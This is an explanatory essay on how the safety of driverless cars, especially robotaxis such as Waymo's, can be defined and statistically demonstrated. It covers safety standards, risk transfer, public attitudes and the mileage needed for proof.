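# Can Driverless Cars Be Shown to Be Safe Enough?

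## What a driverless car is and what it depends on

A driverless car is a road vehicle that drives itself with nobody at the wheel. Sensors, computers and software do the whole job of a human driver, and engineers call the combination an automated driving system, or ADS. Most driverless cars that the public can ride in are robotaxis, which passengers order in an app and pay a fare to use.

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, began running cars without a driver on roads near Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017 and opened a paid service there in December 2018. Growth was slow for years. Several carmakers and start-ups that had promised robotaxis by about 2021 missed their dates, and Ford closed its partner Argo AI in 2022. Robotaxis are now common in several American and Chinese cities, and by Waymo's own figures its cars have had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human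 drivers would have had over the same distance. That safety record also depends on the depots, control rooms, mapping teams and road authorities that support the cars.

### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the scale from 0 to 5 that companies and regulators use to sort automated vehicles. A vehicle's level depends on whether a person or the vehicle does each of three jobs: steering and controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, and bringing the car to safety when something goes wrong.

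Level 2 is driver assistance. The system steers and controls speed, while a human watches the road constantly and must step in immediately when needed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which owners of ordinary Teslas can subscribe to, is Level 2. The car may cross a town without anyone touching the wheel, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver. A Level 3 system also watches the road, within limits, and the human must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system drives, watches the road and handles problems without human help, so it needs no driver as long as the car stays within set conditions. A Level 5 car would have no such conditions and could go anywhere a competent human could drive. Nobody runs a Level 5 service. Robotaxis are Level 4 and operate only in bounded areas.

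The difference between Level 2 and Level 4 matters a good deal when interpreting crash records. At Level 2, an attentive human driver catches some of the machine's mistakes before they cause crashes. A Level 2 car's crash record therefore reflects the human and the machine together, and shows little about how the machine would perform alone.

A Level 4 car's operational design domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which the company intends it to drive. A company can make its service safer by teaching the car to handle a hard situation or by keeping the car away from it. Waymo did the latter in November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eleven incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, none involving a collision or an injury. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways,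 Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide, and the recall that followed made the withdrawal its interim remedy. The withdrawal shrank the cars' domain without making them better at recognizing closed lanes. A safety figure for a driverless car therefore applies to one domain at one time, and readers need to know both.

### One trip, step by step

A four-mile evening trip from a flat to a railway station starts at a depot, hours before the passenger opens the app. Staff there charge the battery, wash the sensors, check the tyres and brakes, and hold back any car with a fault. They may not work for the company that wrote the software. In the partner fleets of Pony.ai, a Chinese developer, Pony.ai supplies the car with its driving system, a ride-hailing platform finds the passengers, and a local firm manages and maintains the fleet, as Pony.ai's finance chief explains in 每经网's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成*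 (2026). If a smeared lens causes a crash in such a fleet, the local firm is responsible for the lapse, though the public will probably blame the software.

Once the car is moving, its sensors measure the surroundings many times a second. Most robotaxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras. Software turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "cyclist" or "bus". Many developers also load a detailed map of kerbs, lane lines and traffic lights, which a mapping team has recorded beforehand by driving the streets. The ADS can match the sensor readings to the map to locate the car far more precisely than satellite positioning could. But the map goes out of date as soon as a road crew shifts a lane. The car then depends heavily on the road authority to announce the works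 and make sure the cones are placed where both human drivers and the ADS can interpret them.

The software then predicts what other road users will do. Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead and a van is stopped at the kerb in front of her. The software might give a 70% probability that she slows down behind the van and a 30% probability that she swings out around it. Engineers derive these probabilities from recordings of earlier traffic, so their accuracy depends on the quality of the recordings and on whether cyclists on this street ride much as the recorded cyclists did.

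The planning software has to choose a path and a speed that will be tolerable in both cases. It generates many candidates, scores them for collision risk, traffic law and comfort, and repeats the process a moment later. At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres a second. If the ADS needs 0.3 seconds to react and the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, it stops in about 19 metres, 4 before braking starts and 15 after. At 20 mph it stops in a little over 9. Slowing to 20 mph before the van therefore shortens its stopping distance by about ten metres, in case the cyclist swings out.

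Control turns the plan into steering angles and brake pressure, and it depends on the vehicle's manufacturer and, again, on the depot. If worn tyres on a wet road cut the braking from 6 to 4 metres per second every second, the stopping distance at 30 mph rises from 19 metres to 26 or 27. A plan based on good grip would then be wrong, even if the software had predicted the cyclist's movements well.

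Half a mile further on, the traffic lights are out and a police officer is directing cars by hand. The ADS has to recognise the officer, read the gestures and follow them instead of the junction's usual rules. Rivers reports that Waymo's other November recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to, a fault Waymo had already fixed with new software by the time it filed the notice.

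A lorry beside a row of cones blocks the lane near the station, and the planner finds no acceptable path, so the car stops. The ADS sends pictures over the mobile phone network to a remote assistance centre, with a question about whether the lane is closed. A member of staff answers and may suggest a way round, but the ADS keeps control of steering and braking throughout. In remote driving, by contrast, a person elsewhere operates the steering and pedals, and a one-second delay in the connection could cause a crash. Remote assistance can tolerate such a delay because the car is stopped or driving itself while it waits. Remote assistance still needs a phone signal and an available member of staff, and operators have at times lacked one or the other.

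If no answer comes, a sensor fails, or fog becomes too thick for the design domain, the ADS tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the car is usually at a standstill. At best the car stops in a parking space at the kerb, and at worst in a live traffic lane with its hazard lights flashing. In a live lane, it needs a roadside crew to fetch it and police to steer traffic around it until the crew arrives.

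### Reliability, safety and the system around the car

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a part, a person or an organisation does its specified job for a given time under given conditions. A brake controller with a 99.99% chance of working through a day's driving would fail about once in 27 years in one car. In a fleet of 4,488 cars, the number that Waymo recalled, there would be a failure about every two days. This is why designers fit a second means of braking.

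Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. A reliable system can still be unsafe, because the job it was specified to do may be the wrong one. For example, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan lost their connection to the company's cloud platform on the evening of March 31, 2026, which triggered a rule that made them stop where they were. About 80 to 100 cars stopped on ring roads and other main routes. Traffic jammed, and several drivers ran into the car in front of them. The AI Incident Database's *Entity: Baidu* page puts the number of stopped cars at 100 or more and notes that police reported no injuries.

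On this account the stopping rule worked as intended, stopping each car when its link failed, so a more reliable version would have stopped just as many cars. The rule is sensible for a single car on a quiet street, but it created the danger when a hundred cars stopped at once on an urban expressway. The account may need correcting, since Baidu had still not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). But Chinese standard-setters drew much the same lesson. 凤凰网科技 reports that a draft national standard they completed in June would require an ADS to use its own on-board systems to handle a lost connection.

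This fault lay in the combination of the car, the phone network, the cloud platform, the road and the traffic behind, so nobody could have found it by testing one car's brakes, or even one whole car. Researchers call such a combination a sociotechnical system, meaning machines, people, organisations and rules that together produce the result. A robotaxi service is one, and the evening trip to the station involved most of its parts.

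### Who runs driverless cars in late 2026

Fleet sizes come from several documents, some more reliable than others. Waymo's figure is reliable because it comes from a recall. Pony.ai's comes from a Hong Kong stock exchange filing under its Chinese name, 小马智行's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The figure for WeRide, a Chinese rival, is second-hand, from 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), and may include the driverless buses and street sweepers WeRide also makes. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* takes Tesla's figure from a tracker that combines public data with volunteers' reports. Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately...* (2026) gives Baidu's scale in cities and kilometres.

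| Operator | Reported scale | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 vehicles | late November 2026 | Rivers |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 robotaxis | September 30, 2026 | 小马智行 |
| WeRide | over 1,800 vehicles, 13 countries | July 31, 2026 | 虎嗅网 |
| Tesla | over 1,300 vehicles | December 2, 2026 | Kothari |
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | 30 cities, over 390 million km in total | October 2026 | Gasgoo |

Amazon's Zoox, Avride and Motional also run robotaxi services. Waymo was open to riders in 14 American cities at the start of September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The Chinese companies are expanding abroad. Baidu runs a commercial driverless service in Dubai, and Pony.ai began driverless rides for invited passengers in Zagreb, Croatia, in September.

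A registered car is not always in service. Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, in Texas by late November, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Miles driven are a better measure of scale, and by that measure Waymo is further ahead of Tesla than the table suggests. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert 2026) estimates that Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla in late October.

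Companies' mileage totals also need care because they count different things. Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 are miles with no human in the driver's seat, whether or not the car carried a passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to show that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, but nearly half of its miles there carried no passenger. Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles in December without explaining whether that includes trips with a human supervisor on board. Baidu's total of 390 million kilometres, or about 242 million miles, includes driving that was not fully driverless. When its count stood at 350 million kilometres, in the second quarter, only some 240 million of them were fully driverless, according to FintecDaily. The figure to compare with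 Waymo's is therefore about 150 million miles.

These totals will soon look small if the companies keep to their plans. Pony.ai is aiming for 3,500 robotaxis by the end of 2026. Waymo wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, up from about 4,000 in October (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Whether cities should welcome them depends on what would count as safe enough and what would count as showing it.

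## What "safe enough" could mean

Any driver, human or machine, will sometimes crash, so "safe enough" has to mean something less than perfect. Governments and engineers have proposed several standards, and a fleet can meet one while failing another.

### Four standards

The simplest standard is positive risk balance, which requires an ADS to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a German panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car executives, made this a condition of licensing, calling for "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". The commission accepted risks that technology cannot yet remove, provided the balance is positive. Koopman and Widen note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that the German car industry has used the idea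 as its main guide ever since.

Checking the balance means comparing the ADS's harm per mile with that of human drivers in comparable conditions. The result depends heavily on what counts as comparable. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than human-driven cars, where the whole gain comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. Switching on the ADS makes these cars more dangerous than they would be with a human driving, so the fleet is safer than the average car on the road but less safe than equally modern cars driven by humans.

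Absence of unreasonable risk is the usual test in vehicle safety standards and recalls. It requires that no risk remain that society would judge unacceptable. In recalls, regulators apply it by looking for specific defects, such as a steering wheel that comes loose or a robotaxi that drives into flood water. Waymo's November recall over closed freeway lanes is another example. The incidents hurt nobody, so they did not affect the injury average, but they had an identifiable cause that regulators could make Waymo fix.

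A fleet can also pass this test and still make the roads more dangerous. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The cars miss subtle hazards and rely too much on quick reactions. Crashes rise because the cars are riskier than the mature drivers they replaced, but engineers can't identify a faulty part or line of code to recall.

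Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and Britain's roads safer than they would be without the cars. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, stresses that "careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired.

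How much higher depends on how unevenly crashes are distributed among drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one serious crash per million miles, while reckless or impaired drivers cover the other 10% and have six per million. The average is then 1.5. An ADS that is 10% safer than average would have 1.35 serious crashes per million miles, which satisfies positive risk balance but is 35% more than a careful driver has. To match the careful driver, its crash rate would have to be a third below average.

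Nobody has measured the careful and competent driver's crash rate, though, and the draft principles instead describe behaviour: controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic law, dealing safely with other road users and adapting to conditions. The UK Government expects that cars which behave this way will also produce better results on the road. That is plausible, but it can't be tested until the cars have driven enough. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, some because they thought it was too low and others because they doubted the cars could reach it.

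Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks that no single standard will do. He proposes a set of constraints, all of which a driverless car would have to meet:

- no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles
- the ability to avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver
- no substantial rise in risk for any identifiable group of road users
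- no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall
- obedience to road rules, except where a reasonable driver would depart from them
- no behaviour that could cost a human driver a licence
- conformity with the industry's own safety and security standards
- no increase in harm from the transport system as a whole

The method comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used the word "satisficing" for setting a threshold for each thing that matters and accepting any design that meets them all. Koopman does not demand perfection on any of them, but exceeding one threshold by a wide margin does not make up for missing another. One objection is that some of these thresholds could keep a life-saving car off the road.

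### The case for early deployment

The best-known version of that objection comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute. They modelled US road deaths in 500 possible futures, varying how fast driverless cars improve, how fast people adopt them and how much people drive. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of those futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and eventually cover 80% of American miles. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070.

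Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures, and in the short term in most of them. The main reason is that the stricter policy starts twenty years later. The argument also relies on the cars getting much safer after they go on sale. American roads killed about 37,000 people in 2016. A fleet that stayed 10% safer than humans would save about 3,700 lives a year even if it replaced every human driver, or 185,000 over fifty years. Nearly all of the 1.1 million comes from the later improvement, which RAND's researchers expected because the software learns from the miles it drives.

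Kalra warned that a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry. She did not conclude that cars should go on sale as soon as they were slightly safer than the average driver, and said the right threshold was "probably somewhere in between". RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company, and had worked on Google's driverless car project, but said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the work.

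The argument applies less to Waymo today than it did to the industry in 2017. If Waymo's own figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes is right, its cars are already near the level that RAND called nearly perfect, at least for that kind of crash and within their operational design domain. The dilemma is more serious for newer companies, and for Waymo whenever it moves to harder roads.

In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, complained similarly that people had demanded perfection from driverless cars while tolerating human drivers, whose crashes kill over 36,000 Americans a year. He wanted regulators to judge the cars on data from millions of miles and to give less weight to viral videos. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated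 Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo illustrate the harm of delay with daily deaths. They report that 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, or about 108 a day.

Their paper also covers the history of the airbag, which is probably the best precedent. Frontal airbags saved an estimated 50,457 American lives between 1975 and 2017. Airbags had also killed about 320 people by the start of 2009, and early designs were especially dangerous to some occupants, such as those sitting out of position. Carmakers kept fitting airbags and redesigned them to reduce the danger. The overall total justified keeping airbags, but it didn't show which occupants needed a better design.

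### When the average hides who is hurt

Koopman calls a concentration of incidents with a common feature a risk hot spot, and he uses an extreme case to test whether a lower average risk is enough. In it, driverless cars replace all human drivers tomorrow and US road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every one of the 10,000 is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman does not expect this to happen, but he argues that hardly anyone would call the result acceptable, even though it satisfies positive risk balance by a factor of four.

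Defenders of the average can reply that the 30,000 people saved are just as real as the children, and are harder to picture only because nobody can name them. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths also favors the driverless cars. If a typical victim today loses 40 years and a child loses 70, the yearly loss falls from 1.6 million years to 700,000. And since everyone goes through childhood, a person born into Koopman's world would have about a quarter of today's lifetime risk of dying on the road. On this view, the children's deaths are a reason to fix the cars quickly, but not to bring back human drivers.

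The German Ethics Commission considered how to program a car for an unavoidable crash. It thought that a rule to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it lowered every road user's risk equally. Everyone would then have reason to agree to the rule in advance, much as people have reason to accept vaccination before anyone knows who will suffer a side effect. Koopman's schoolchildren have no such reason while they are at school, because their risk has gone up. Their parents could fairly object that other people were made safer by putting their children at greater risk.

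In practice, a company that knew its cars were killing children outside schools could usually keep them away from schools until it had a fix, and still save most of the 30,000 lives. The choice is harder when the fix takes years. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. If those are yearly figures, holding the fleet back for a year to protect the pedestrians would result in 900 more deaths overall. Koopman's constraints rule the car out regardless, and they give no way to judge how long a delay is justified. He concedes that meeting them may save "not-quite-as-many lives" at first. His approach is convincing when a fix is quick or cheap, but much less so otherwise.

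The pedestrian example is a case of risk transfer, in which total harm falls but some group is worse off than before. Cars killed 7,522 pedestrians in the United States in 2022. If driverless cars tripled that number and eliminated every other road death, the total would still drop from about 40,000 to about 22,600. The benefit would go to people who could afford the rides, while the additional deaths would all be among pedestrians.

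An average can hide a higher risk to a small group. In the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020), Simon Burton, a safety engineer at the parts maker Bosch, gives the example of highway workers. An ADS that tended to misidentify them would rarely encounter one, so its overall record would barely worsen. If workers accounted for 1% of deaths, a fleet that tripled their risk and halved everyone else's would still cut total deaths by 47.5%.

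Official bodies differ on how strictly to protect each group of road users from added risk. A European Commission expert report of 2020, which Koopman and Widen summarise, recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before. Britain's draft principles rule out only a "disproportionate" increase for any group, which leaves room for a small one. One argument for the looser wording is that some groups will look worse by chance. If twenty independent groups each have a 5% chance of looking worse through bad luck alone, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Showing that a group really faces more risk therefore requires a plausible cause as well as a worse figure.

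The causes of some hot spots are clear before anyone is hurt. Koopman's examples include driving into closed construction areas, blocking fire engines and passing stopped school buses. These incidents add nothing to an injury count, but thousands of cars running the same software will encounter the same situations.

### Blame and avoidable crashes

Companies often point out that other drivers caused most of the crashes their cars were in. Fault matters for insurance and in court, but it is a poor measure of safety, because a car can be blameless in a crash that a better driver would have avoided.

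The stopping distances from the trip to the station show the difference. At 30 mph the car needs about 19 metres to stop. If another driver runs a red light and the ADS could detect this from 30 metres away, it has room to stop with 11 metres to spare. A collision would then be the other driver's fault, but also a failure of the ADS. If the other car comes into view only when the ADS is 10 metres away, braking can't prevent the crash, and the ADS reaches the point of impact at about 23 mph.

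Even then, the ADS might have done better by slowing down earlier. At 20 mph it stops in a little over 9 metres, so it would have stopped in time if it had approached the blind junction at that speed. Waymo uses a model of an ideal human driver, who is never impaired or distracted, as a benchmark. Koopman criticises this model because it covers only how the driver responds once the conflict is visible. He would also ask whether the car had already slowed near a playground or a chaotic crowd, as a good defensive driver would.

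Scanlon and colleagues, who are researchers at Waymo, accept that society expects an automated driving system to start fewer crashes and also to avoid crashes that others start. One safety standard that Britain's Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, considered was a car as safe as a human driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault. That option would have judged the car by whether it was to blame for a crash. The careful and competent standard is more demanding in this respect, because a careful driver also looks out for other people's mistakes.

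Avoidability is also a difficult standard to apply, because almost any crash looks avoidable in hindsight. In workshops for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), members of the public looked at descriptions of road incidents and tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. Regulators who used the standard would have to define in advance what such a driver could see and how fast they could react.

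### Risk per mile and risk per head

All the comparisons so far have held the amount of driving constant. Deaths equal the risk per mile multiplied by the miles driven, so a country with safer cars can still have more deaths if people travel much more. If the risk per mile halves and travel grows to 2.5 times its current level, deaths rise by 25%, because 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25. If the population stays the same, each person's risk also rises by 25%.

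That is an illustration, not a forecast, but growth on this scale has happened before. In 1976, 44,525 people died on American roads, or 3.35 for every 100 million miles driven, according to Scanlon and colleagues. By 2024 the rate had fallen by 64%, to 1.20, but deaths had fallen by only 12%, because Americans were driving about 2.5 times as far. The population had also grown, so the risk per person fell by more than 12%, though by much less than the risk per mile.

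Whether driverless cars would bring another such increase is uncertain. Koopman expects cheaper rides to add miles and to draw passengers from buses and trains, which are safer per passenger-mile, but he cites no study for the size of the effect. Kalra and Groves treated it as an unknown and varied it across their futures. If driverless cars halved the risk per mile, travel would have to double before deaths returned to their old level, and if they cut the risk by 80%, it would have to grow fivefold.

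Robotaxis add miles by driving empty. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in September carried no passenger, so the fleet drove almost two miles for each mile of passenger travel. If such a fleet had half the crash risk of a private car per mile, it would cause about as many crashes per mile of passenger travel as the private car. Human taxi drivers also cruise without passengers, so robotaxis would compare more favorably with taxis than with private cars.

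Extra travel also has value. One reader replied to Koopman that a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways would reduce crashes, but that society would rightly refuse it. A blind passenger who can now visit friends across town adds miles and a little risk, and few people would consider her trip a failure of safety policy. A passenger who switches from the train adds risk for a smaller benefit. Under Koopman's constraint on the whole transport system, both trips would count against the cars. The British Act's second aim is to make roads safer than they would otherwise be. Depending on how ministers measure this, it could also account for growth in traffic, which a comparison of driving skill would miss.

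### How much safer the public wants the cars to be

In surveys, people usually want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, showed 499 people scenarios with different levels of traffic risk. Different respondents judged different levels, and the researchers fitted a curve linking each level to the share of people who accepted it. They concluded that the public would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths, as Insurance Journal (2018) reported. The risk would have to fall a hundredfold, to about the level of trains and airliners, to be broadly acceptable. In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, one of the researchers called the results of this single survey "not conclusive".

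More recent British figures are less extreme. In December 2024 the consultancy DG Cities asked 1,000 people whether they would use a driverless car at each of several levels of safety, with the results that Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports:

| Safety compared with a careful and competent driver | Willing to use the car |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
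| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | about 75% |

Parity with a careful driver, which the British government proposes, would therefore be enough for little more than a third of people. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for widespread introduction was almost twice as high if the cars would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% as if they would make no difference. A modest improvement seems to matter a lot to these respondents, which is hard to reconcile with a public that insists on 75%. However, the surveys asked different questions, and using a car oneself is different from accepting it on the street.

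Many respondents also underestimate how dangerous the roads are now. Collisions on British roads killed or seriously injured 29,711 people in 2023. The average guess in the DG Cities survey was 11,402, and 92% of respondents guessed too low. Driverless cars that caused 15,000 deaths and serious injuries a year would roughly halve the toll, but someone who believed the average guess might well conclude that they were more dangerous than human drivers.

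In *How safe is safe enough?*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2021) offered another explanation for the high demands. After three studies with 4,566 participants, they blamed two biases, people's distrust of algorithms and their habit of rating themselves as better drivers than average. Both biases proved hard to shift, and the researchers suggested that advocates of driverless cars may have been wrong to emphasize safety so much.

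The second bias may be less of a mistake than it sounds. In the invented example of careful and reckless drivers, a reckless minority raises the average risk so much that nine-tenths of the driving is safer than average. A careful driver who switched to a car 10% safer than average would be taking on more risk, and would be right to ask for a safer one. Pedestrians and cyclists have a different interest because they are exposed to reckless drivers as well as careful ones. They tend to view driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers do, according to earlier research by Hulse and colleagues reviewed in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026).

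Participants in the British workshops, held in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, described good driving as anticipating hazards, choosing a suitable speed and treating other road users considerately. They rarely mentioned casualty rates, which suggests that most people don't think about safety in percentages. They liked the careful and competent standard more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They also distrusted safety claims that came directly from manufacturers and wanted an independent body to check them, using evidence that included real-world results.

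A few people asked for a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The UK Government left one out of its draft because it judged that early British fleets would be too small to show within the next few years whether they had met it. It also noted that collision figures only become available after the cars have been allowed onto the road.

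## How much a count of miles can prove

Early British fleets will prove little because road deaths are rare. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. At that rate, ordinary drivers would cover 10 million miles without a death about nine times out of ten, so a driverless fleet that does the same has shown almost nothing. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts the number of miles needed at anywhere from under two million to over 200 billion, depending on what the fleet's owner wants to prove.

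### From no deaths to an upper limit

Suppose a fleet has a true death rate of r per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which for a tiny r is almost exactly e^(−rn). The higher the true rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To bring this limit down to the human rate, a fleet must drive 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death.

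The 95% confidence level means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles with no deaths. The probability that a fleet with that record is at least as safe as human drivers may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible that was before the test. The 95% level is only a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, while 99% confidence would require 422 million.

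### Three questions, three mileages

Driving 275 million miles can show only that the fleet's death rate is at most the human rate, and only if nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to estimate its death rate closely. The random scatter in a count is roughly its square root, so an estimate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would have that many in about 8.8 billion miles.

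The paper's last question is how far a fleet must drive to show that it is 20% safer than human drivers. The answer is 11.3 billion miles, over which there would be about 124 deaths at the human rate and about 99 at a rate 20% lower. At that distance, a fleet that is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing the test, and a fleet no better than humans has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The paper also gives a figure of 5 billion miles, but at that distance the safer fleet would fail half the time. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

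| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is at most the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| It is 20% safer than humans, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

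Kalra and Paddock converted these distances into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, or 21.9 million miles a year. At that rate, the 275 million miles would take 12.5 years and the 11 billion would take about 500. The assumed fleet was generous for 2016, when Google had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles.

### What 271.3 million miles would show

Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles fall just short of 275 million. The company publishes no separate count of fatal crashes, saying it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The upper limit on the death rate depends on how many deaths there have been. If there has been one, the limit is the rate at which one death or none would happen only 5% of the time, which is 4.74/n, where n is the number of miles driven. For two deaths, it is 6.30/n.

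| Fatal events in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles | Miles that would bring the limit down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |

Human drivers at the 2013 rate would have had about three deaths over this distance. A fleet no safer than humans would have one death or none about one time in five, so a single death would be weak evidence of what looks like a large improvement.

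If Waymo had no deaths, whether it would have passed depends on which year's human death rate is used. It would have passed against the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires 250 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock warned that the human rate changes, and it has fallen from 1.73 in 1994. Their figure of 1.09 also includes motorcycles, which had about 23 deaths per 100 million miles, and every kind of American road, whereas Waymo has driven mostly on city streets.

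Chance errors in the human crash rate hardly matter, although some researchers thought uncertainty about that rate would increase the required mileage further. Waymo tested the effect of such errors by recalculating a comparison based on 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, using benchmarks drawn from different amounts of human driving. Once the benchmark covered more than 100 million miles, adding billions more barely changed the margin of error, because nearly all the uncertainty came from the small number of Waymo crashes. Comparing the fleet with the wrong drivers or the wrong roads is a more serious mistake that driving further doesn't correct.

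### What counts as an event

The table also shows that one fatal event more or less makes as much difference as about 150 million miles of driving, so the rule for which crashes count matters a great deal. Waymo counts a crash regardless of who caused it, and classifies it by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car and crashes in which its car was in a valid parking space, because police data leave out human-driven cars in the same situations.

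Under these rules, a speeding driver who hits a Waymo waiting at a red light and dies adds one event, while a motorcyclist who swerves around a badly stopped Waymo and is killed by a lorry adds none. Someone asking whether the ADS drives well might want to count the second death and not the first. That would be legitimate if the human benchmark were changed in the same way, but leaving out blameless drivers would lower the benchmark too. If the benchmark halved, a fleet would have to drive 550 million miles without a counted death to show that it matched it.

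Another problem is that sources count different things. RAND's 1.09 is a count of people killed, while Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make the fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is. A collision that killed three people would be one fatal crash but three deaths, and mistakenly treating the deaths as separate events would raise the upper limit from 1.75 to 2.86.

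Whatever rule a company uses, it should choose that rule before there is a crash to apply it to. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks and methods in advance, which removes one chance to choose a convenient definition afterwards.

### Whether injuries can stand in for deaths

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so answering each of RAND's questions for injuries takes about a seventieth as many miles as for deaths. Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, more than the RAND table requires for any injury question. Over that distance, human drivers at RAND's injury rate would have injured about 209 people, which is plenty for a comparison. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark.

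A common objection to RAND's death figures is therefore that they leave out most of the evidence. A car that is much better than human drivers at avoiding injuries is probably better at avoiding deaths too, so its safety can be judged before there is enough data on deaths alone.

The objection is largely right, and a rough calculation shows how much it matters. RAND's rates imply one death for every 71 reported injuries. If Waymo's crashes had the same mix of severity, 82% fewer injury crashes would mean about 82% fewer deaths. Waymo's cars would be as deadly as human drivers only if their injury crashes were about 5.6 times as likely to kill someone as human drivers' are. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is stronger evidence, because those crashes would have to be 20 times as likely to kill.

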